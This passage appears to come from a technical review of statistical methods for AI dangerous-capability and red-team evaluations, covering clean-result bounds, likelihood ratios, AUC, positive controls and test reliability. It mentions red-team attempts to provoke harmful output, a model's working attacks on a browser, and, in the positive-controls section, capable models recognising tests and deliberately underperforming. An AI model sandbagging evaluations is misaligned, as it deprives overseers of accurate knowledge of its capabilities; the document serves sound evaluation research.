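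Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real capability boundary and gives special weight to a move from 0% to 1%. This is hard to defend for the test sizes it mentions, a few dozen to a hundred runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% fails all 100 runs 37% of the time, so one success in 100 is barely distinguishable from none.

### Where repeated attempts stop paying

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the cost of the run. Irregular thinks these assumptions fit attackers who target many poorly defended systems and are unlikely to face consequences. They fit badly when a skilled group attacks one well-guarded target, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders or permanently close the route. The chance of success in the first few attempts then matters more than the cost.

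Independence can also fail because successes cluster. Suppose a model always breaks into 1% of systems and never into the rest. Its average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 different systems has the expected 63% chance of getting into at least one, but an attacker who tries the same system 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting in.

Retries also help less when the person making them can't tell whether an attempt has worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Their success rate rose by 25.2 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was correct, but by 9.3 points when they were not. A network attacker usually gets that feedback at once, but a novice with a plausible virology protocol may need weeks in a laboratory to get it. Running the model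 is then a small part of the total cost.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

An upper bound describes which rates are still plausible, but a developer also has to decide whether the evidence is enough to release a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this decision as a choice between two hypotheses. Red-team evaluations try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security vendor.

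Under her first hypothesis the model has an unacceptable harm rate p_u, and under the second it has a lower, acceptable rate p_s. She usually sets the acceptable rate at half the other. The likelihood ratio of a clean result compares how probable that result is under each:

Λ₀ = [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]^n

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller ratio lowers them. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, no successes on all 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the model has the unacceptable rate.

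To find the number of prompts, Kaur sets a required ratio τ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]

The required ratio, τ, depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let L be the loss from releasing an unacceptable model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unacceptable. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss once the odds fall below 1/L, so τ = 1/(L × O₀). If L is 100 and the initial odds are even, τ is 0.01. For an unacceptable rate of 1%, the developer then needs 915 clean results.

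The starting odds matter as much as the costs. A developer who initially sees only a 10% chance that the rate is the unacceptable one needs 478 clean results to reach the same decision. A regulator who disagrees with that 10% can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the test results.

Kaur sets out how many clean results each kind of claim requires:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
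| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of attempts with no successes also supports an upper bound on the success rate, though perhaps a very loose one. For AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful output in 174.

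The harm rate at the top of each column is the rate the evaluator has chosen to try to exclude, not a known property of the model. Each tenfold reduction in that rate multiplies the required number of items by about ten. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. It supports every claim in the first column, only the weakest in the second, and none in the others. She concludes that public suites are adequate for common harms but much too small for rare, catastrophic ones, where developers need other kinds of evidence.

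Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than showing that one model's rate is acceptably low. An evaluator needs 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power.

### From harmful outputs to capabilities

The suites that Kaur examined mostly count harmful outputs. A model that refuses every request produces none, whatever it can do, so finding no harmful outputs on AdvBench is no evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. Her formulas also apply to capability tasks, because they hold for any series of independent runs that either succeed or fail.

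Her usual assumption that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one fits capability tests less well. Evaluators often want to distinguish a model that succeeds 1% of the time from one that can't do the task at all. If the acceptable rate is zero, a result of no successes is more informative, and the number of runs needed to shift the odds by a factor of 100 falls from 915 to 459.

Changing that assumption also changes what a single success means. With 520 prompts and her usual rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output favours the acceptable rate of 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average. If the acceptable rate is zero, one genuine success disproves the claim that the model is incapable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise treats a success as conclusive evidence that the model has at least that much capability.

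Running a capability task costs far more than sending a prompt. Each run of Irregular's network challenge costs $40.18, so the 459 runs needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $18,400 for that one task. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would cost about $185,000.

Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred requests, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. By that standard, the experts who guided Astra's attack on a browser ran one trial. If it had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 95%. A skilled campaign can still provide strong evidence if it nearly always succeeds with models that have the capability and rarely with others. Evaluators have to measure how often it succeeds with capable models by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability.

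### What nine company disclosures reported

A reader can do these calculations only if the developer publishes the counts. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one result for which a company gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. None of the nine explained how the cases were related in enough detail for a reader to interpret such a rate. She calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so it does not describe current practice. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for instance, gives the number of items in its biology tests, and a reader can work out the number of correct answers from the scores.

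The one exact count comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that Anthropic scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

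### Testing whether a rate is below a stated level

A test that permits no successes can fail a model whose success rate is very low but acceptable. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test a claim of absence with a one-sided hypothesis test, which can allow a few successes. The evaluator assumes that the model's true success rate is at least p₀, and concludes that it is lower only if a model with a rate of p₀ would have that few successes at most 5% of the time. The paper derives exact versions of the test and curves of its power, which is the chance that it correctly clears a model whose rate is below p₀.

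The table gives an illustration in which p₀ is 10%. Each row has the fewest runs that permit the stated number of successes.

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 1% | Chance of clearing a model at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 88% |

The longer tests are no more likely to clear a model with a 10% success rate, and they wrongly hold back fewer models with low rates. An evaluator has to choose the row in advance, because someone who starts with 29 runs and adds 17 after seeing a success gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass. Plans that allow for stopping early need different limits.

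Some tests have too few runs to support the claim in question, whatever the result. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 runs of a test 12% of the time, so no result from 20 runs could rule out a rate that high. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say that several widely cited evaluations are underpowered for the policy claims made from them. How strong this criticism is depends on the success rate that a policy claim implies, which developers' thresholds leave open to argument. OpenAI, for example, does not attach a success rate to its High or Critical thresholds.

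### Several capabilities at once

A battery of tests usually covers several capabilities, which makes at least one wrong result more likely than it would be with a single test. Suppose a developer runs twelve independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. By the same arithmetic, if a model is exactly at the level to be ruled out on all twelve capabilities, the developer has up to a 46% chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent.

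Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections, named after Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twelve must meet a level of 0.42%. For a test that permits no successes, this raises the number of runs needed to exclude a 10% rate from 29 to 53, and to exclude a 1% rate from 299 to 546. The extra runs are worthwhile if the developer publishes twelve separate claims and different readers will rely on different ones.

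Simes's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.42%, the next with 0.83%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that all twelve capabilities are present. In its basic form, this shows only that at least one is absent, which is little help in deciding on a release. The procedure is more useful for raising an alarm. The evaluator then tests the opposite hypothesis, that all twelve are absent, and rejecting it shows that at least one is present.

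A developer who wants to release a model usually needs to claim that all twelve capabilities are absent. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests. If any capability is present at p₀ or above, the claim is false, but the developer would make it only if that capability's own test gave a false pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. Because the model must also pass the other eleven tests, they can only make a false claim less likely.

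This claim is hard to establish because even an acceptable model can easily fail one of the twelve tests. If each test has a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of clearing an acceptable model, the chance that all twelve clear it is 0.8^12, or 7%. A developer who planned each test separately at that power would hold back an acceptable model 93% of the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing it on all twelve, each test needs a power of about 98%. In the illustration with p₀ at 10%, suppose the model's true rate is 1% on every capability. With 29 runs per test and no successes allowed, it would pass all twelve tests 3% of the time. With 61 runs and two successes allowed, it would pass them all 75% of the time, and with 76 runs and three allowed, 92%.

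## Measuring whether a test separates capable models from others

The calculations so far assume that a model with a dangerous capability would succeed on the test more often than a model without it. Evaluators call this property discrimination, for both single items and whole tests. Item discrimination is how sharply success on one item separates stronger from weaker models, and evaluators can estimate it from the test results alone. To check whether a whole test separates capable models from the rest, they also need reference models whose capability they know from other evidence.

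### Items that strong models get wrong

The usual measure for an item is the item-rest correlation. The evaluator gives the test to many models, then correlates their results on one item with their total scores on the other items. Suppose five models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the other items. If only the top three solve an item, its item-rest correlation is 0.87. If only the models that scored 20, 30 and 50 solve it, the correlation is −0.58. Item response theory, which a later section covers, has a discrimination parameter with a similar purpose.

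*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports this correlation for 567 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, using results from 66 models from before November 2023. Question 496 has a correlation of 0.84, so models that did better on the rest of the test were much more likely to get it right. Questions 55 and 374 have correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these two.

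A correlation near zero means that success on the item is barely related to whatever the other items measure. The question may be ambiguous or far too hard, or it may need a different skill. A clearly negative correlation is more suspicious. It means that stronger models do worse on the item, often because the answer key is wrong. Among the 144 MMLU questions that fewer than a fifth of the models answered correctly, the average correlation was −0.017. Guessing would get 25% on these four-option questions, so many of them probably have either a wrong key or a wrong option that attracts most models.

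*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested how well a low correlation identifies wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. The key was wrong for 98% of the 100 items with the lowest correlations, and for 88% of the lowest 200. These figures may be too high, because language models also judged which keys were wrong. If strong models share a misconception, they will fail an item whose key is correct, and the judges may call that key wrong because they have the same misconception.

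In a dangerous-capability test, a low correlation is a reason to examine an item but not to delete it automatically. If no current model can solve an item, its correlation is undefined, but the item may still detect the capability in the next model.

The estimate is also unreliable with few models. With ten models, an item unrelated to the skill will show a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. The estimate depends on the choice of models too. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six models at a time and flagged items on which success fell as models got stronger, by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of items when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when they came from several families. Estimates are more stable with more models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized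 Item-Level Data Releases* used 122 models on a harder version of MMLU, and leaving out all the models from any one developer barely changed which items had high or low correlations.

Even a high correlation shows only that an item agrees with the others, which may all share a flaw. The same paper analysed 1,000 items from bAbI, a test of simple deduction with questions such as which animal a given wolf fears. The items fell into three clusters, which matched the correct answers ("sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat") rather than any difference in reasoning. The items therefore separated the models partly by which animal they tended to name. A biology test could have a similar problem if some models refuse most of its questions. Its items would correlate well with each other largely because they all measure refusal.

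### Sensitivity, specificity and how common the capability is

A test with a cut-off score flags some models and clears the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of capable models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of models without the capability that it clears. The table uses an invented example of 1,000 models, one in ten of them capable, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

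| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not capable | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Only half of the 180 flagged models are capable, even though the test correctly classifies 90% of capable models and 90% of the others. Of the 820 cleared models, 810 (about 99%) lack the capability, compared with 90% of all the models tested. Being cleared therefore lowers the chance that a model is capable from 10% to 1.2%.

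Likelihood ratios describe the effect of a result without assuming how common the capability is:

LR of a flag = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR of a clear = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In this example, the likelihood ratio is 9 for a flag and 1/9 for a clear result. The odds that a model is capable start at 1 to 9, so multiplying by these ratios gives 1 to 1 after a flag and 1 to 81 after a clear result.

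If half of all models were capable, 90% of the models flagged by the same test would be capable, but so would 10% of the models it cleared. A developer that keeps using one test while its models improve should therefore expect each negative result to be less reassuring than the last, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### The ROC curve and the AUC

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. In another invented example, four capable models score 72, 64, 58 and 41, and five others score 55, 47, 40, 33 and 20. A cut-off of 56 flags three of the four capable models and none of the others. Lowering it to 41 flags all four capable models but also two of the others.

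The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, the AUC, is 1 if some cut-off separates the groups perfectly and 0.5 if the test does no better than chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained that the area is also a probability. For a test of AI models, it is the chance that a randomly chosen capable model scores above a randomly chosen one that lacks the capability. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the capable model scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. A tied pair would count as half.

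The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so evaluators can calculate it before choosing a cut-off. For the same reason, a high AUC doesn't show that the cut-off in use is well chosen. With a cut-off of 80, the test in the example would miss every capable model, and its AUC would still be 0.90.

It also leaves out how bad each of the two mistakes is and how common the capability is. Suppose one model in ten is capable and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. If missing a capable model also counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per model tested is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 at the cut-off of 56 and 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36 at the cut-off of 41. If a miss counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss rises to 2.5 at 56 but stays at 0.36 at 41. The cut-off of 41 is the better choice once a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

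Hanley and McNeil thought it important to separate a test's ability to discriminate from the decisions people make with it, which is reasonable for comparing tests in early research. But a developer about to release a model has already chosen a cut-off and needs the sensitivity and specificity at that point. These can differ a great deal between two tests with the same AUC, because their ROC curves may cross.

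### The width of the interval depends on the number of models

An AUC comes from a sample of reference models, and the sample is usually small. If A is the AUC, n₁ the number of capable models and n₀ the number of others, Hanley and McNeil give its standard error as:

SE = √( [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ × n₀) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random capable models both outscore a random incapable one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random capable model outscores two random incapable ones. For planning, Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A).

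With an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is about 0.739 and Q₂ about 0.781. For 10 capable and 20 other models, the standard error is 0.083. The 95% interval runs from 0.69 to just over 1, but is cut off at 1 because an AUC can't be higher. The test may put the wrong model first in almost no pairs or in almost a third of them.

| Capable models | Other models | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
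| 10 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.077 | 0.70 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.062 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.041 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

Quadrupling the number of both capable and incapable models halves the standard error. Adding only incapable models, which are easy to find, reduces it much less. In the table, adding 180 incapable models reduces the error less than adding ten capable ones. The size of that difference depends on the approximation for Q₁ and Q₂. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, adding ten capable models would reduce the error about as much as adding 180 incapable ones.

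The number of items doesn't appear in the formula. A longer test may raise the AUC somewhat by measuring each model more precisely, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of models. If ten times as many items raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88, the standard error with 10 and 20 models would fall only from 0.083 to 0.076, while using ten times as many models instead would cut it to 0.026.

The normal interval is unreliable for small sets of models, as it is for short tests. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested several methods by simulation. With 40 cases in all and a true AUC of 0.9, three common intervals covered the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval calculated on the logit scale, ln(A/(1 − A)), stayed close to 95% and can't go above 1. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic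 Valve Replacement* shows how to get this interval from Hanley and McNeil's formula, by dividing the standard error by A(1 − A), building the interval on the logit scale and converting the ends back. For 10 and 20 models, this gives 0.61 to 0.95, with a lower end below the plain interval's.

The formula itself is less certain with so few capable models. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with a method that uses the full set of scores, on 40 sets of molecules ranked by a program. The two methods agreed closely overall, but differed most in the two sets with the fewest positive cases, which had 8 and 16.

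Sensitivity is also hard to estimate precisely, because only the capable reference models count towards it. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* had 12 malignant cases in its test set, so its sensitivity of 91.7% (11 of 12) had an exact confidence interval from 61.5% to 99.8%. If a capability test flags 9 of 10 capable models, the interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. If the true sensitivity were 55.5%, with specificity still at 90% and one model in ten capable, about 5% of the cleared models would be capable, compared with 1.2% at a sensitivity of 90%.

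It is also hard to show that one test discriminates better than another. Hanley and McNeil calculated that researchers need 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.825. Giving both tests to the same models would reduce the number, but for most dangerous capabilities nobody has close to 176 models known to be capable. A claim that a new test separates models better than the old one therefore usually has to rest on the content of the items.

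### Models from one family

Hanley and McNeil's formula treats the reference models as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review of medical studies, warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. The same problem arises when several reference models are versions of one AI model. In an extreme case, suppose the 10 capable models are versions of two underlying models, the 20 others are versions of four, and all versions of a model score alike. The sample then amounts to two capable models and four others, and the standard error rises from 0.083 to 0.20.

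It is less clear how much models resemble each other in practice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

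*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that, on rough numerical estimates, the average errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

If every model finds the same items hard, all the scores fall together and the ranking may not change. For the AUC, the formula goes wrong when some models within a group tend to score high or low together, and neither study measured exactly that. Until someone measures it for a given battery, the cautious course is to count checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model as a single reference model. Choosing models from different developers probably helps too, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest it helps less among the most accurate models.

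### Positive controls

If a positive control, a model known to be capable, fails a test, the procedure is too weak, and another model's failure is little evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur shows how to use results from such controls to measure how much evidence a failure provides.

Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports the capability in a model that doesn't, for instance because a scorer mistakes a plausible but useless attack for a real one. Kaur's per-trial discrimination is:

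κ = | log₂[ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ] |

The unit is the bit, and each bit from a clean result halves the odds that the model is capable. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean trial gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. This is the likelihood ratio of 1/9 from the earlier example expressed in bits, since q₁ corresponds to sensitivity and q₀ to one minus specificity. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to give the same number of bits.

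If both rates are 0.9, a clean trial gives no bits, because it is equally likely whether or not the model is capable. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five clean trials give only 2.92 bits, less than the single trial above. A high success rate on a positive control is therefore not enough, and the evaluator also has to run the procedure on models without the capability and count the false positives.

Kaur says, without citing a survey, that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. She acknowledges that q₀ is harder to estimate than q₁ and suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious value of κ.

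The same caution should apply to q₁. If the procedure succeeds on the control in 9 of 10 independent campaigns, the lower limit for q₁ is 55.5%. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean trial then provides about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. Repeating the campaign on one control shows only how often the procedure works on that model. Other capable models may be harder to expose, for example if they recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

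The bits from several trials add up only if the trials fail independently. If a procedure always misses a certain 10% of capable models, repeating it won't detect them.

The control should also be close to the threshold. Astra, which developed working attacks on a browser, could serve as a positive control for some cybersecurity tests, but a test that detects Astra might still miss a model barely above the threshold. There is no public positive control for the Critical level in biology, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the sensitivity of those four tests. A team of human specialists who have the skill could stand in for the missing model, although people and models may find different items hard.

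### Who decides which models are capable

Every figure in this section except the item-rest correlation depends on first sorting the reference models into capable and incapable. If that sorting is based on the test's own scores, the result is circular. Suppose an evaluator labels every model above the cut-off capable and the rest incapable, then computes the AUC from the same scores. Every "capable" model outscores every "incapable" one by definition, so the AUC is exactly 1 regardless of what the test measures.

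The circularity is often less obvious. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of its scores on the High tests. Someone who used Astra as a capable reference model because of that classification would find that the tests detect it very well. Hu and colleagues order their models by performance on the benchmark they are examining, so a seriously flawed benchmark could produce a flawed order. They acknowledge this and interpret their results as conditional on that order. The item-rest correlation has the same weakness because it compares each item with the rest of the same test.

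Better evidence comes from a different kind of measurement, such as an expert-supervised attack on a real target or a laboratory trial with novices. These are expensive, which is one reason reference sets are small. Another written test is a cheaper standard, but the AUC then mainly measures how far the two tests agree.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, as with any claim of absence. The most useful comparison is with models that are strong in general but fall short on the dangerous task. Evaluators could instead use old, weak models that nobody disputes lack the capability, but even a test of general knowledge would separate those from current frontier models almost perfectly. Medical researchers face a similar choice. Kottas and colleagues note that early diagnostic studies may take their controls from healthy volunteers or from patients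 with a similar disease.

Some labels will remain disputed, and in a small set of models one label can change the AUC a lot. In the nine-model example, the only capable model that scored below any model labelled not capable was the one with 41. If the evaluator relabels it as not capable after seeing the scores, the AUC rises from 0.90 to 1. People other than the test's designers should therefore assign the labels before anyone runs the test, and publish their evidence for each one. The evaluator can then recalculate the AUC with each disputed label reversed and report the range.

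## How much precision more items, runs and sources buy

An evaluator who can do 250 runs might give a model 250 items once each, or 50 items five times each. The first plan gives a much more precise score, because a score varies with the choice of items as well as from run to run.

For each item, the model has a success rate, the share of runs it would pass if it repeated the item endlessly. The between-item variance, σ_b², measures how much these rates differ from item to item. The within-item variance, σ_w², measures how much single runs scatter around the rate for their item. The average of m independent runs of one item has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, because repetition cancels some of the scatter but leaves the item as easy or hard as it was. Averaging over n independent items divides that total by n:

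Var(score) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n × m)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Extra items reduce both terms, but extra runs of the same items reduce only the second.

Suppose the between-item variance is 0.16 and the within-item variance is 0.08. They add up to 0.24, which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result for a model that passes 60% of its runs (0.6 × 0.4). The table shows four ways to allocate 250 runs.

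| Items | Runs of each | Standard error for items of this kind | Standard error for these items only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 125 | 2 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 5 | 5.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 25 | 12.8 points | 1.8 points |

The third column is for generalized accuracy, and the last is for benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and the first term of the formula is omitted.

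In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) also conclude that a fixed number of runs should be spread over as many items as possible, with items repeated only when there are no new ones left. This assumes that a new item costs no more than another run of an old one, which is often false for expert-written items.

The same paper gives a simpler formula for the standard error, √( p(1 − p) / nm ), which treats every run as a new item. For 50 items run five times, it gives 3.1 points, but the correct figure is 5.9. Miller warns against pooling runs this way and uses the spread of the item averages instead.

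Precision grows slowly even when every run uses a new item. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. In the illustration, the evaluator needs 1,000 items in total to cut the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.5.

### What repeated runs add

With 50 items in the illustration, the standard error is 6.9 points after one run of each item and 5.9 after five, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.7. Repetition helps more when the model is less consistent. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each item twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can cut the variance by at most two thirds, which reduces the standard error by 42%.

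The intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the variance that lies between items. Mustahsan and colleagues measured it on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly and had an intraclass correlation of 0.304. GPT-5's was 0.745 to 0.774 on the two easier levels. Running each question endlessly would therefore cut the standard error of a single-run score by about 45% for GPT-4o, but by only 12% to 14% for GPT-5.

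An evaluator needs to run some items at least twice to estimate these shares. The variance between runs of the same item, averaged over items, estimates σ_w². The variance of the item averages, minus σ_w²/m, estimates σ_b². In the illustration, the item averages over five runs would have a variance of 0.176, and subtracting 0.08/5 leaves 0.16.

Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison of two models, because run-to-run noise makes up more of the remaining error. Suppose both models have the variances above, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across items. The standard error of the difference is 6.2 points with 50 items run once and 3.6 points with 50 items run five times. With 250 items run once, it is 2.8 points, so new items are still better, but by much less than before.

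*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

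### Reliability and the length of a test

A test's reliability also rises with length. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that becomes k times as long, where r is its current reliability:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For a test with a reliability of 0.70, real differences between models contribute 70 of every 100 parts of the variation in scores, and error contributes the other 30. Doubling the test's length halves the error to 15 parts, so reliability rises to 70/85, or 0.82. Quadrupling the length gives 0.90, and reaching 0.95 would take about eight times the original length.

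The formula assumes that the added items measure the same skill as the old ones, separate the models equally well and have independent errors. If the designer adds only items that every model solves, the reliability doesn't change, because each model's total rises by the same amount.

The formula also assumes that all the error shrinks as the test grows. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if a language model judging the answers tends to favour particular systems, only adding judges, not items, reduces that error. Suppose 10 of the 30 parts of error in the example come from the judge. Quadrupling the items then raises the reliability to 0.82 instead of 0.90, and no number of items can raise it above 0.875.

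A test's reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If a test has a reliability of 0.70 for one group of models, it has a reliability of only 0.37 for a group whose true scores are half as spread out, and the evaluator would need four times as many items to bring it back to 0.70. A reliability estimate based on both weak and strong models therefore exaggerates how well the test separates the latest ones.

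Mustahsan and colleagues describe an intraclass correlation of 0.75 or more as good reliability, but their correlation is a different quantity, which measures how consistently a single model passes some items and fails others. If every model always passed the same items and failed the rest, the correlation would be 1, even though the test couldn't distinguish between the models.

### Items that share a source

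Items often come in groups that share a template, a codebase or a test environment. A model that solves one item in a group is then more likely to solve the others, so each further item from that group adds less information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the score. With v items from each source and a correlation of ρ between items from the same source:

design effect = 1 + (v − 1) × ρ

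Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. It equals the number of items when ρ is 0 and the number of sources when ρ is 1.

Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions, three for each protocol. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 4.0 points. If ρ, the correlation between results on questions about the same protocol, were 0.3 (an invented value), the design effect would be 1.6, the effective sample size about 98 and the standard error 5.1 points. The 95% interval would then run from about 38% to 58%, still above the cut-off of 36.4%. It would include the cut-off only if ρ were above about 0.68.

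When an evaluation has many groups, the evaluator can measure this effect from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group. These terms raise the standard error when a model tends to pass or fail those items together. On MGSM, which puts each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

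### A hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how using few sources affects a test's precision. It used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small mathematics model attempted 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant. For each of four designs, Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems from this pool, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same and using 16 attempts per problem.

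| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, so the problem could not be detected from their width. A common remedy is to resample whole templates from the results. This worked well with 50 templates, but with ten the intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time, because so few sources provide little information about how much sources differ.

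Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 on these templates. By the textbook formula, 100 problems from ten templates therefore give about as much precision as 13 independent problems. Unlimited variants of the same ten templates would raise that only to 10/0.74, or 13.5.

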